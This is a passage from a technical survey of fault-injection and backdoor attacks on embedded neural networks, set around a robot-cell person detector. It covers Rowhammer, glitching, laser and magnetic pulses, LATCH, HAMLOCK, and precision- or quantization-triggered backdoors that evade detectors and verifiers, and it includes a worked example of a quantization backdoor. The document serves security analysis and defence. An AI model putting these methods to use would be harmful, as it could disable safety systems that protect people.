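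The two studies agree that random errors in the 8-bit weights themselves do limited harm unless there are very many of them or they hit the early layers. Quantization removes the most destructive fault of floating-point networks, the flipped exponent bit, from more than 90% of the stored bits, which moves the weak point to the small remainder.

Besides biases, that remainder may include the scale factors that quantized networks store. Changing one scale factor rescales every weight that shares it. *Your Scale Factors Are My Weapon* describes a backdoor attack that changes scale factors in vision transformers, which are image networks that process a picture in patches.

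The 2019 attack shows that even the 8-bit weights are safe only from random flips. An attacker who knows the weights can find a dozen bits that ruin the network when flipped together. A designer can therefore count quantization as protection against soft errors in the weights, but not as evidence that the network will withstand an attack.

### Which devices Rowhammer can reach

Almost all the attacks in this section rely on Rowhammer, which works because DRAM stores each bit as charge in a leaky capacitor. The chip has to refresh the charge, typically every 64 milliseconds. Repeatedly accessing one row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh changes its value.

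Rowhammer therefore requires that the network's parameters be in DRAM and that the attacker can run a program on the same machine. The program doesn't need administrator rights, but it must influence where the parameters are stored in memory. The attacker must also know the weights or, for CoarseHammer, the architecture. On-chip SRAM holds each bit in a transistor circuit that continually restores it, and flash traps charge behind an insulator, so neither has the charge leakage that Rowhammer exploits.

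| Device | Parameters in DRAM | Other people's programs | Exposure to Rowhammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller with only on-chip SRAM and flash | No | No | None |
| Linux board that runs one manufacturer's software | Yes | Not normally | Only after a break-in by other means |
| Shared gateway or edge server | Yes | Yes | Direct |

The robot cell's microcontroller belongs in the top row, so its designer can rule out Rowhammer, but not other ways of flipping bits. Microcontrollers with external memory need a closer look, because some external memory chips use DRAM cells. Even with those chips, Rowhammer would be possible only if the microcontroller ran a hostile program.

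On the Linux board, an intruder who already controls the program that stops the arm can disable the stop without Rowhammer. Rowhammer helps only if the intruder is confined to a less important program, such as a remote-maintenance tool, and uses the shared memory to get around that restriction.

Networks that run on a graphics processor (GPU) may also be vulnerable. Many embedded processors combine a CPU and a GPU on one chip with shared memory. Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) showed in *BridgeHammer* that a program on the CPU can plant a backdoor in a network that the GPU then runs. Across three image networks at 8 and 32 bits, the attack's success rate averaged 88.9%, and accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3%. But they used a desktop Intel processor and assumed that the attacker can pause the victim's program at exact moments. Linux normally lets only the same user or an administrator do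 that, so running the detector under a separate account would block this version of the attack.

### The missing experiments

The statistical argument holds for accidental bit flips but not for flips an attacker chooses, and more tests with random flips can't change that. We don't yet know whether an attacker can make chosen flips in a real embedded product and cause it to act dangerously. Desktop experiments that measure only accuracy can't answer that question.

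For devices with DRAM, a decisive test would use a commercial board that runs its own quantized detector and controls a machine. The attackers would get an ordinary user account, no access to the detector's weights and a fixed amount of time. The testers would count how often the machine failed to stop for a person. They would also count how often the program crashed or the machine stopped needlessly, since those outcomes would reveal the attack. (In the desktop test of CoarseHammer, fewer than 3% of attacks on the image and speech networks crashed the program.) If skilled attackers almost never produced a dangerous failure on several boards with different memory chips, a designer could reasonably treat bit flips on such products as a reliability problem. If attackers regularly succeeded, bit flips would be a security problem, however rare natural flips are.

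The most useful experiment for microcontrollers would repeat the comparison of number formats on the chip itself, using a network small enough to fit and damaging weights and biases separately. If faults in the biases cause most of the failures there too, the weakness that Abumandour and colleagues found doesn't depend on Rowhammer, and any attacker who can physically disturb the right few bytes could exploit it.

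## Can an attacker cause useful faults in a real device?

Rowhammer doesn't work on a microcontroller without DRAM, but someone next to the device can disturb the chip directly. Researchers first proposed such attacks against cryptographic chips, where a well-placed fault can reveal a secret key (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026, *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*). An attacker who targets a neural network on the same kind of chip can instead aim to control the network's answer.

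An attacker can fairly easily make a network give some wrong answer, but making it give the one they want is much harder. An intruder in the robot cell wants the detector to report anything except "person" for as long as they are within reach of the arm. Making the detector hang doesn't help them, because a sensibly designed controller then stops the arm.

### Four ways to disturb a chip

A processor works in steps set by a clock signal. At every tick it stores the results of the last step, so its circuits must have finished by then. A clock glitch adds a tick too early, so the chip stores an unfinished result. A voltage glitch briefly disturbs the power supply, for instance with a dip that slows the circuits so much that they don't finish before the tick. Both affect the whole chip, so the attacker can choose when the fault occurs but not where.

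Electromagnetic fault injection uses a short magnetic pulse from a small coil to induce currents in the chip's wiring. Gaine, Moëllic and colleagues (2023) explain in *Fault Injection on Embedded Neural Networks* that the resulting voltage changes alter how long signals take to pass through the logic, which can corrupt an instruction or make the processor skip it. Laser light creates a current in the silicon where it lands, which can flip a bit. If the bit belongs to an instruction, the instruction may turn into one that does nothing. Both methods therefore often cause the same fault, an instruction skip.

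| Method | Access needed | Cost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock glitch | Control of the chip's clock | Low | A chosen moment, whole chip |
| Voltage glitch | The chip's power supply | Low | A chosen moment, whole chip |
| Magnetic pulse | A coil almost touching the chip, usually with the case open | Low to high | A chosen moment and a small region |
| Laser | The bare silicon, after opening the chip's package | High | A chosen moment and a tiny spot, sometimes a single bit |

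Sources disagree about how expensive magnetic pulses are. Gaine and colleagues group them with lasers as moderate to expensive, while Hommes and colleagues call them affordable. Kučerák and colleagues used a commercial pulse generator that they describe as low-cost, and moved the coil with a 3D printer's mechanism.

Besides having the equipment, the attacker must find the right spot on the chip. On the microcontroller that Gaine and colleagues tested, the area where a magnetic pulse caused usable faults measured 0.2 by 0.1 millimetres, about 1/800 of the surface of the 4 by 4 millimetre chip.

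### Skipping one instruction

In *DeepLaser* (2018), Breier's group claimed to be the first to attack neural networks with physical faults. Their target was the 8-bit microcontroller on an Arduino Uno, a popular hobby board. They opened the chip's package and fired a laser at the chip while it computed an activation function, which turns a neuron's total into its output.

The program for ReLU has two branches, one that passes on a positive total and one that outputs zero. After the first branch, a jump instruction sends the processor past the second. When the laser made the processor skip that jump, both branches ran, and the neuron output zero whatever its input. For the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the laser removed the minus sign, so an output of 0.9 became 0.1. The attack on softmax failed because the chip returned either nothing or invalid values.

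These faults changed the answer of a toy network with 12 hidden neurons. The researchers also simulated many faults in the last hidden layer of a realistic classifier of handwritten digits. To succeed more than half the time, the attack had to disturb at least half of the layer's neurons if they used sigmoid and three quarters if they used ReLU. In a layer of 40 neurons, that means 20 to 30 well-timed laser shots for a single image, and the attacker still can't choose which wrong digit the network outputs.

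Gaine and colleagues got a much larger effect from one fault by targeting a loop. They ran a small network with about 71,000 parameters on a Cortex-M4, a common 32-bit microcontroller core, to sort pictures of clothing into ten categories. The network's first layer applies 32 filters to the picture, one after another. After each filter, a branch instruction sends the processor back to start the next one. If the processor skips that instruction once, the loop ends and the remaining filters never run.

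The earlier the loop ended, the lower the accuracy fell. In simulations, accuracy stayed between 75% and 82% when the loop ended at the 17th filter, although almost half of the filters were missing. Gaine and colleagues then repeated the attack with real magnetic pulses on 100 pictures, of which the undisturbed device classified 77 correctly. The results almost matched the simulation, except that some pulses had no effect and others crashed the board. A laser shot during the first filter reduced accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing.

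An attacker gains more control by disturbing the last step, where the device picks the answer. Hommes and colleagues describe two experiments (Fukuda et al., 2022; Lee et al., 2025) in which a clock glitch ended the loop that computes softmax early. Only the first class then received a score, so the device chose that class for every input. In the robot cell, this would make the detector miss people if the first class were "empty floor", or stop the arm if it were "person".

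In 2025, Malik and colleagues attacked an accelerator on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reprogrammed. According to Hommes and colleagues, the accelerator compared the class scores one after another to find the highest, and a single clock glitch made it skip a class the attackers had selected, so it could no longer give the correct answer.

Hommes and colleagues object that this is not a targeted attack in the usual sense, because the attacker chooses which class to exclude but not which one replaces it. The objection is fair for a classifier with many classes, but an intruder in the robot cell only needs to exclude "person". If the logits are 9.0 for person, 3.8 for vehicle and 0.6 for empty floor, excluding "person" makes the answer "vehicle", and the arm keeps moving. The practical obstacle is access, since according to Hommes and colleagues, the clock-glitch attacks on hardware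 accelerators all assume that the attacker knows the circuit design and can alter the chip's internal clock very precisely.

### Pulses with a lasting effect

Kučerák and colleagues attacked the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator that runs networks for a host computer and whose internal design is not public. They removed the casing, found a sensitive spot and fired one pulse per trial, 256 times for each of three networks. Each pulse came either while the network was running or one second before it started. After each pulse, the stick classified 512 photographs.

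| Network | State of the stick | No clear change | Small change in accuracy | Collapse until reload | Stick hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Running | 146 | 1 | 61 | 48 |
| ResNet-50 | Running | 122 | 7 | 79 | 48 |
| VGG-11 | Running | 64 | 41 | 48 | 103 |
| ResNet-18 | Idle | 175 | 0 | 47 | 34 |
| ResNet-50 | Idle | 138 | 0 | 68 | 50 |
| VGG-11 | Idle | 91 | 60 | 75 | 30 |

The 18% to 31% of pulses mentioned earlier are the ones that caused these collapses. The idle trials also show that the attacker doesn't have to send the pulse while the network is running. A pulse that arrives before the calculation can only damage something the stick has stored, such as weights, program instructions or settings. Kučerák and colleagues couldn't determine which of these was damaged.

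A lasting fault also needs far less precise timing. The pulses in this experiment were accurate only to within milliseconds, which is much too coarse to target a single instruction. Position still mattered a great deal. When the researchers fired 2,750 pulses at random positions over the idle stick, only three, or about one in 900, caused a clear collapse.

However, the attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the network gives. Kučerák and colleagues examined 22 collapses of ResNet-50 in detail. In 12 of them, the network gave the same answer for every picture, but that answer differed from one collapse to the next even though the pulse was the same. In the other 10, the answers covered about 350 classes instead of the usual 640, and roughly 23% still matched the undamaged network's.

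With a thousand classes, an attacker can sabotage the model this way but cannot control the result. A detector with three classes would give the attacker better odds of causing a useful fault. Suppose that it fails as ResNet-50 did on the idle stick, and that it is equally likely to get stuck on any of its three answers. Of 256 pulses, 68 would cause a collapse. About 37 of those would leave the detector stuck, about 25 of them on "vehicle" or "empty floor". About one pulse in ten would therefore hide every person until the next reload. About twice as many pulses would hang the device, which should stop the arm and alert the staff.

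Nobody has tested whether a small person detector fails in this way, so the calculation shows only that random errors can be more useful to an attacker when there are few possible answers. In the experiment, Kučerák and colleagues used only one stick and ran no comparison series without pulses. They argue that an unrelated cause is unlikely because the collapses were concentrated at particular spots on the chip, and when they repeated one test on another day, the counts differed by at most one.

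### A fault that triggers a backdoor

Hommes and colleagues found a way to use a simple fault to make a network give an answer the attacker chose. In their attack, LATCH, someone plants a backdoor in the network before the device is delivered, and a physical fault later triggers it. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker buys a board with the same chip and looks for a fault that reliably turns one particular value in the calculation into a known number.
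2. They alter the network so that this number, in this position, leads to the class they want. They can do this through the training data or by editing the finished weights.
3. Once the device is in use, they cause the fault. The network produces the chosen answer, and without the fault it behaves normally.

The target value lies in a feature map, the grid of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In one version, Hommes and colleagues set this value to the equivalent of 127, the highest signed 8-bit number, in a tenth of the training examples and labelled those examples with the target class, so the network learned to associate the two. In another version, they edited the weights of the later layers to create a path from that position to the target class's logit. The path carries a large signal when the value is 127 and no signal when it is zero, as it usually is.

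In LATCH, a crude disturbance can produce a specific wrong answer because that answer is already built into the weights, and the fault only has to change one value to trigger it. The same fault would usually not affect a network without the backdoor, because changing a single value rarely changes the output. In the other attacks, the wrong answer depends on what damage the fault happens to do.

Hommes and colleagues tested LATCH on Cortex-M4 microcontrollers running 8-bit networks that classify handwritten digits or the everyday objects in CIFAR-10. They report a fault success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the intended number, and an attack success rate, which is the share of those faults that then lead to the chosen class. The attack success rate was 100% in every on-device test, so the fault success rate in those tests is also the share of all attempts that led to the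 chosen class.

| Task | Altered value | Success per attempt, magnetic pulse | Success per attempt, voltage glitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | One pixel of the input | 34.3% | 32.2% |
| Digits | One value after the first layer | 20.2% | 99.9% |
| Digits | One value after the second layer | 17.8% | 100% |
| Objects | One value after the second layer | 5.8% | 100% |

The near-perfect voltage results came from a slower chip on a board made for glitching experiments, whereas the magnetic pulses worked on an ordinary, unmodified evaluation board. In a further test, the researchers aimed the pulse at a single instruction, the fast multiply-and-accumulate operation that optimised networks use on this processor, and succeeded in 13% of attempts. At that rate, the formula for repeated tries gives a 75% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. In the experiment, 76% of first successes came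 within ten attempts.

How dangerous these rates are depends on how many decisions in a row the attacker must corrupt. A camera-controlled gate that opens after a single "authorized" answer is vulnerable even at 13%, because the attacker can keep trying and the failed attempts mostly look like normal operation. The robot cell checks every frame, and a LATCH fault affects only the frame in progress, so an intruder needs three successful faults in a row to stay hidden for three frames. The chance of that is 0.2% if each fault succeeds 13% of the time, but 99.7% if each succeeds 99.9% of the time. At the higher rate, the rule of looking three times gives almost no protection.

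An intruder in the robot cell would want to choose the network's answer and make it last, which neither experiment achieved. The pulses on the Neural Compute Stick had a lasting effect that the attacker couldn't choose, and LATCH produced the attacker's chosen answer for only one frame.

LATCH also requires the attacker to have access to the model before delivery and to the device afterwards. Someone with access to the model could instead plant an ordinary backdoor, which reacts to a printed pattern and needs no coil, but inspectors are less likely to find a LATCH backdoor. Hommes and colleagues ran four standard detection tools on their digit networks. All four found the backdoor triggered by a pixel, but only one found the backdoor triggered after the second layer. On the object networks, three tools found the pixel version and none found the second-layer version. The tools that miss it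 mostly look for a trigger in the picture, and LATCH leaves the picture unchanged.

An attacker who controls the chip's production does not need to cause faults. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, an attack by researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida that divides a backdoor between the model and the chip. When a picture contains the trigger, such as a coloured square, up to three neurons in the altered model produce unusually high values. A hidden circuit in the chip detects those values and adds a large amount to the logit of the class the attacker chose. On the malicious chip, the simplest version misclassified every picture with the trigger. Without that chip, the same model misclassified fewer than 1% of them, so a test on a different chip would not reveal the problem. The attack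 requires both an altered model and a dishonest chip supplier.

### Accelerators that bypass the operating system

On larger devices, an attacker may be able to reach the network's memory through software. In *Speed Kills*, Danduri and Machiry (2026) examined seven AI accelerators, from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. They found that a malicious app could make six of them carry out privileged operations on its behalf, and they estimated that this affects over 100 million devices and more than 128 chip designs.

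An operating system gives each program its own region of memory, and the main processor blocks attempts to read or write anywhere else. The accelerator accesses memory directly, outside these controls. An app can therefore use the accelerator to read or write memory that the app itself is not allowed to touch, which security researchers call a confused deputy attack.

Whether the flaw exposes a model depends on whose memory the accelerator can reach. In a slide presentation with the same main title, *Speed Kills*, Danduri explains that all programs share one set of page tables on the accelerator, which translate its addresses into physical memory. The accelerator does not record which program may use which region. Danduri concludes that programs can interfere with each other's memory even where the operating system's own memory is protected. Weights and results pass through shared memory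 of this kind, so a malicious app could probably change them. However, the slides do not demonstrate this on a model, and the paper's main result concerns privileged operations in general.

If this route works on a model, it is more dangerous than Rowhammer, because the attacker would not need to find a weak memory cell in the right place. They could write the exact bit that a one-bit backdoor requires. They could also overwrite the network's output directly, or attack the program that stops the arm. A more accurate or more robust network would not help, because the underlying problem is a failure to separate programs.

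Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security company Eclypsium remotely altered a chatbot's answers by changing its weights in memory. The chatbot ran on an Nvidia data-centre platform, a much larger machine than an embedded device. The attack took less than a minute, but it required access to a management or data-processing chip and certain protections to be switched off. Nvidia replied that strong memory protection blocks the attack.

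As with Rowhammer, the attacker must first run a program on the device, which rules out this route on the robot cell's microcontroller.

### Is physical access already enough?

Sceptics doubt that an attacker who can open the case would use a coil to inject faults. In the robot cell, the attacker could instead bridge the contacts of the stop relay, replace the software or feed false images into the camera's data link. *DeepLaser* similarly concedes that changing a network's input directly is normally easier than using expensive equipment to inject a precise fault into its input layer.

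Work on real products supports the sceptics. To attack the person detector in a Wyze consumer camera, the security company HiddenLayer began with the camera's firmware and ordinary software vulnerabilities. NCC Group (2026), another security company, lists an attack on a Serbian student activist's phone among real-world USB attacks. The attackers had physical access to the phone and used flaws in Linux driver code.

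The laboratory conditions are another weakness. Hommes and colleagues compare 17 earlier experiments with physical faults on neural networks. Twelve used microcontrollers, four used FPGAs and one used the Neural Compute Stick. None of the listed targets is a complete machine. In the experiments by Gaine and colleagues and in the magnetic-pulse tests of LATCH, the target also sent a signal that triggered the equipment at the right moment. A product doesn't send such a signal, although Hommes and colleagues suggest that an attacker could find the right moment by measuring the chip's power use or emissions.

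Defenders of the research reasonably reply that the simpler attacks are easy to detect and that safety engineers design for them. If someone unplugs the camera, a well-designed controller stops the arm, and a chip that accepts only software signed by its manufacturer will reject an attacker's replacement. By contrast, the Neural Compute Stick kept returning answers after its accuracy collapsed, without any sign to the host that they were wrong.

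Some attackers also have plenty of time alone with the device. Doorbells and parking monitors are mounted in public places, where an attacker can reach them at night. In other cases the attacker owns the device. For example, a driver who wants a monitoring camera to report that he is awake can open the case at home and practise for weeks.

A third reply is that an attack may not require any fault in the victim's device. Two of the 17 experiments used faults to extract information about a model's weights, one with a laser and one with magnetic pulses. The MIT AI Hardware Program gives the example of a home security system, where someone who knows the weights that identify an intruder can stage an image that lets them in. An attacker could buy one unit, extract its weights in a workshop and design a pattern that works on every unit with the same weights, without having to train an imitation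 from 50,000 queries. The pattern would still have to work through the camera lens and against the rest of the system.

It is less clear whether an attacker can practise the fault itself on one unit and then use it on another. LATCH assumes that they can. Kučerák and colleagues, who had only one stick, do not claim that the positions and settings they found would work on a second.

The sceptics' argument is convincing for a device in a locked cabinet in a supervised factory. It is much weaker for devices that strangers can reach or that the attacker owns, and it doesn't apply to stealing weights from a purchased copy.

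None of these studies identifies a physical fault attack on a neural network outside a laboratory, and there is no well-known example. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Reloading the model completely restored the Neural Compute Stick every time, so a technician who restarted a failed device would find nothing wrong.

A contest between two teams could settle much of the disagreement. Both teams would practise on purchased copies of a commercial product that controls a machine. They would then get an hour with a new unit, whose firmware sends no timing signal. One team could use only physical faults, and the other could use any other method, such as tampering with a screwdriver or exploiting a software flaw. The testers would count how often each team made the machine act dangerously without stopping it or setting off an alarm.

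If the second team nearly always succeeded first, the designer should fix the easier-to-exploit weaknesses that team used before addressing pulses. If only the team with the coil could get past the other protections, the product's threat model should include physical faults. Repeating the contest on several units would also show whether settings found on one device work on others.

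## Does the device run the same network that was tested?

Attackers who practise on a purchased copy work with exactly the program that runs in the victim's device, but developers often test a different one. They usually train and evaluate a network on a desktop computer in 32-bit floating point, and then software called a converter rewrites it for the device. Accuracy figures, robustness scores and mathematical proofs mostly apply to the desktop version rather than the converted version that controls whether the robot arm stops.

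If the desktop and device versions of a network disagree only on a few borderline frames, a designer can add the difference to the error budget. The disagreement becomes a security problem if an attacker can choose inputs that trigger it, or can supply a network that behaves well on the desktop and badly on the device.

### Where the differences come from

Quantization usually changes a network most, because it rounds every weight and every layer's output. During calibration, the converter runs a few hundred sample pictures through the network to choose the scale factors for this rounding, so different samples produce a slightly different network.

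A compiler or software library then turns the network into instructions for a particular chip. It may merge two layers into one, or compute a layer by a faster method that is equivalent on paper. In exact arithmetic these changes would make no difference, but floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the effect with a short sum:

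2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

The correct answer to (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 1. Single precision, the 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only even numbers. The sum 16,777,217 rounds to 16,777,216, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision, the 64-bit format, has enough digits to give 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the processor subtracts before it adds.

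A neuron with a thousand inputs adds up a thousand products. A processor that handles eight of them at a time groups them differently from one that handles four, which can change how the sum is rounded. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives an example where this changed the label. Two Intel processors classified a picture as a shirt with probability 0.50000011, and an AMD processor classified the same picture as a coat with probability 0.49999996.

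Across 75 server and desktop platforms, Schlögl and colleagues got up to 26 different sets of probabilities from one network and one input. Outputs can vary even on a single chip. On graphics processors, the software times several methods of computing each layer when it starts and keeps the fastest, so the choice can change if the processor is busy during the timing. One Nvidia P100 produced four different outputs in 33 runs. However, labels rarely changed on natural pictures.

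Some differences are plain mistakes. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes a network that compares pictures taken before and after a disaster. On a Jetson, one of Nvidia's small embedded computers, the network lost 3.24 percentage points of detection precision even before it was converted to eight-bit numbers. The paper attributes the loss to a porting bug, probably a mismatch in how the original and ported programs resample an image.

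### How often the answer changes in ordinary use

Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, ran five public networks through four common converters and compared every answer with the original network's. The 34 conversions that stayed strictly in 32 bits changed no answers. No logit moved by more than 0.0045, so an answer could have changed only if its margin was below 0.009. The robot-cell frame with a margin of 0.3 would have kept its answer.

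Conversion to eight bits was less predictable. Every 8-bit version of two networks designed for phones lost between 2.6 and 84 percentage points of accuracy, which an ordinary test would catch. Four 8-bit versions of two other image networks stayed within one point of the original accuracy but changed 2.4% to 4.1% of the answers. One of them introduced 114 errors and corrected 102, so its accuracy fell by only 0.15 points.

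Such a swap could be dangerous in a person detector. If the new errors were missed people and the corrected ones were false alarms, accuracy would barely change, but the arm would keep running more often with someone within reach. The changed answers came mostly from pictures with small margins. In one network, 84% of the changed answers were for the 10% of pictures with the smallest margins.

Rane used desktop processors and GPUs. *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra, 2026) compares 8-bit networks with their 32-bit originals on Raspberry Pi boards, and compares the boards with each other. *AERIAL* (2026) compares simulated 8-bit arithmetic with a real Jetson for two networks that classify brain signals.

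Differences between devices' cameras can affect a network's results more than differences in their arithmetic. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, had five phones photograph the same pictures on a screen. Accuracy was between 59% and 64% on all five, but many pictures were classified correctly on one phone and incorrectly on another. Most of the disagreement came from image processing and compression, and the researchers found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems contributed much. Saving the same photographs at three JPEG quality settings changed the result for 7.6% of them.

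| What differed | Source | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Converter, 32 bits throughout | Rane | None |
| 8 bits instead of 32, accuracy kept | Rane | 2.4% to 4.1% |
| Calibration pictures, accuracy kept | Rane | 1.6% to 4.2% |
| 8 bits instead of 32, Raspberry Pi | Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra | 2.7% to 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi model, 8 bits | Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra | None |
| Real Jetson instead of simulated 8 bits | *AERIAL* | 2.6% and 5.1% |
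| Phone, including its camera | Cidon and colleagues | 14% to 17% |

(The last row counts only pictures that at least one phone got right and another got wrong.)

In ordinary use, then, the order of additions hardly matters, and the budget view can account for quantization if the designer measures the error rate again on the converted network. The designer should use pictures from the product's own camera and count missed people separately from false alarms.

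### Proofs about an ideal network

Formal verification aims to prove a statement about every input in some set, which would be stronger evidence than a measured rate. For example, a program called a verifier might try to prove that no change of up to 8 steps per pixel value turns a particular frame from "person" into "vehicle". A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true. Such a proof would address the concern in the second view about errors that testing missed, at least for the changes it covers.

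Most verifiers reason about an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited the differences between that network and the real program. They used two small image classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples and the verifier MIPVerify.

1. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the answer.
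2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering it.
3. They added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to pixel values between 0 and 1, until rounding errors in the real program tipped the answer.

They tried this with 64 pictures on five implementations of the same arithmetic, and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. Of those, 32 came from a fast method of computing layers that has larger rounding errors than the others.

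One remedy is to prove robustness for slightly larger changes than necessary, as a safety margin. Jia and Rinard object that nobody knows how large the margin has to be, and that whoever supplies the network can magnify the rounding errors. The danger seems small for a network from an honest developer, because the attack started from pictures adjusted so that the verifier could only just prove the network robust on them.

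Szász and colleagues showed how a dishonest supplier could make a network's behavior depend on the precision of the device's arithmetic. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The neuron outputs 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, and the rest of the network uses it as a switch. The network classified 98.11% of digits correctly in one precision and 0.11% in the other. None of the eight published verifiers they tested detected the switch, because each analyzed the network as if it would always run with the arithmetic that hid the switch.

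Szász and colleagues also built switches that respond to the order of additions. One network scored 0.11% on a graphics processor when it classified one picture at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten at a time. All the verifiers caught that switch but missed the hardest variant, which none of the tested computers happened to trigger. The researchers conclude that a proof covers a device only if the verifier accounts for how the device calculates.

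### Backdoors that wait for the right device

A planted switch of this kind is a backdoor triggered by the device the network runs on. The attacker must supply the network or alter it before delivery, and must know roughly what hardware the victim will use. An inspector who tests the network on a different computer sees nothing wrong.

Attackers who can't alter the network can still look for inputs that two computers label differently. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) crafted pictures whose label depends on which mathematics library does the calculation. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD gives the example of a picture labelled "cat" with Intel's library and "dog" with Nvidia's.

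In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) altered the network instead. They chose a picture and adjusted the weights until its two highest logits were almost equal. Then they reordered the weights in ways that would not change the output in exact arithmetic, or flipped up to five bits, until two graphics processors gave different answers for that picture. This worked in more than 94% of attempts for nearly all pairs of processors. The exception was the pair made up of an Nvidia A100 and a virtual partition of the same model, which gave identical results on one of the three networks. The altered networks typically kept 99.8% of their original performance.

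All five processors in the experiment were Nvidia products for data centres and workstations, so we don't know how well the attack would work on embedded chips. The attack also seems poorly suited to a live camera. The backdoor began to fail when pixel values changed by more than about a thousand of the smallest steps a 32-bit number can represent, and a single brightness step from a camera is dozens of times larger than that. An attacker could use it against a system that receives stored files, but no two frames in the robot cell are identical.

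Möller and colleagues could also remove most of these backdoors by training the network a little further on clean pictures. After a single training step, at most 6% still worked. Backdoors this fragile would probably also break when the network is converted to eight bits, though the researchers did not test this.

Other backdoors depend on that conversion. Möller and colleagues cite work by Hong and colleagues (2021) and Ma and colleagues (2023) on backdoors that only quantization activates. The toy neuron's weight scale of 0.005 shows how this is possible. Suppose a dishonest supplier connects 200 features to the "vehicle" logit with a weight of 0.0026 each, and another 200 with a weight of −0.0024. All 400 features are near zero on ordinary frames and rise to 6 when a trigger is in view. At 32 bits the two groups nearly cancel. Quantization rounds 0.0026 up to 0.005 and −0.0024 to zero,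 so they no longer do. For a worker in plain view, the trigger then has these effects:

| Version | Trigger adds to "vehicle" | Person | Vehicle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, on the desktop | 0.24 | 9.0 | 4.04 | Person |
| 8-bit, on the device | 6.00 | 9.0 | 9.80 | Vehicle |

Unlike the GPU attack, a backdoor like this could respond to a printed pattern in any frame. An inspector with only the 32-bit file could test it on an image containing the trigger and still get the right answer.

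According to Möller and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed that an attacker can similarly exploit a compiler's normal, harmless transformations to introduce malicious behaviour. The attack works even if the compiler has not been compromised, so a trusted compiler offers no protection if the network comes from an untrusted source.

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that splits a backdoor between an altered network and a malicious chip, with the chip producing the wrong answer. The attack assumes that a company has an outside supplier make a custom accelerator. The network may be altered before the company sends it to the supplier, or by the supplier. In the simplest version, a hidden circuit in the chip recognises the trigger from the sign bit of one neuron's output. According to Help Net Security, the extra circuits took up at most about 0.1% of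 the chip's area and could also count inferences, staying dormant until a vehicle had covered a certain distance.

Tests on the real device could miss the HAMLOCK attack, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger would see normal answers even from the malicious chip. Swarup Bhunia, one of the paper's authors, told Help Net Security that defenders would need to inspect the manufactured silicon as well as monitor the network in use. However, the researchers designed the circuits in software and did not have a chip made. Their threat model also excludes general-purpose processors, so it does not cover a standard microcontroller like the one in the robot cell.

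### Can whole numbers close the gap?

Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of the additions doesn't change the total as long as the accumulator doesn't overflow. Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra use this to prove that two kinds of ARM processor, which group their additions differently, must reach the same totals. If the weights stay between −127 and 127, each product of two 8-bit numbers has a magnitude of at most 16,256. A 32-bit accumulator can therefore add 131,072 products without overflowing, far more than the layers in their networks require.

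Their measurements agree with the proof. Two image networks gave bit-for-bit identical outputs on both processors for all 500 test pictures, and every intermediate value matched for the 50 pictures checked in more detail. With 32-bit numbers, by contrast, switching the software library on one board changed a small network's exact output for all 1,000 pictures, although no label changed.

Exact repeatability would help verifiers too. Jia and Rinard recommend quantized networks so that the proof and the program use the same arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues also mention this approach. A microcontroller that runs one fixed program and adds into 32-bit accumulators is a good candidate for it.

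But 8-bit storage alone doesn't guarantee exact arithmetic. One instruction on older Intel and AMD processors adds products in pairs and clips each pair's sum at 32,767, so the total can still depend on the order of the products, even though they are all whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's products are 18,000, 18,900, −10,000 and −5,000, which add up to 21,900. The processor gets this total if it pairs each positive number with a negative one. But if it pairs the two positive numbers, it clips their sum from 36,900 to 32,767 and ends up with 17,767.

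Chips can also differ in how they rescale values between layers. If the toy neuron's total were 4250, the next layer would receive 8.5 steps, which one chip might round to 8 and another to 9. The blog post *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7* (2021) explains that Android's tests for accelerator drivers allowed quantized results to be off by one, or by three for a whole network sized for phones. Google had relaxed the tests after chip manufacturers objected. A driver update could change a network's outputs even if the app stayed the same.

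Evidence from embedded accelerators is also less encouraging than the Raspberry Pi results. Rane describes a study by Shin (2026) that ran one quantized network on seven classes of hardware, including automotive chips. The 8-bit answers were identical only where two devices shared integer code, while the 32-bit versions gave the same top answer everywhere. A designer can therefore expect identical results from one program on one type of chip, but has to check any other combination.

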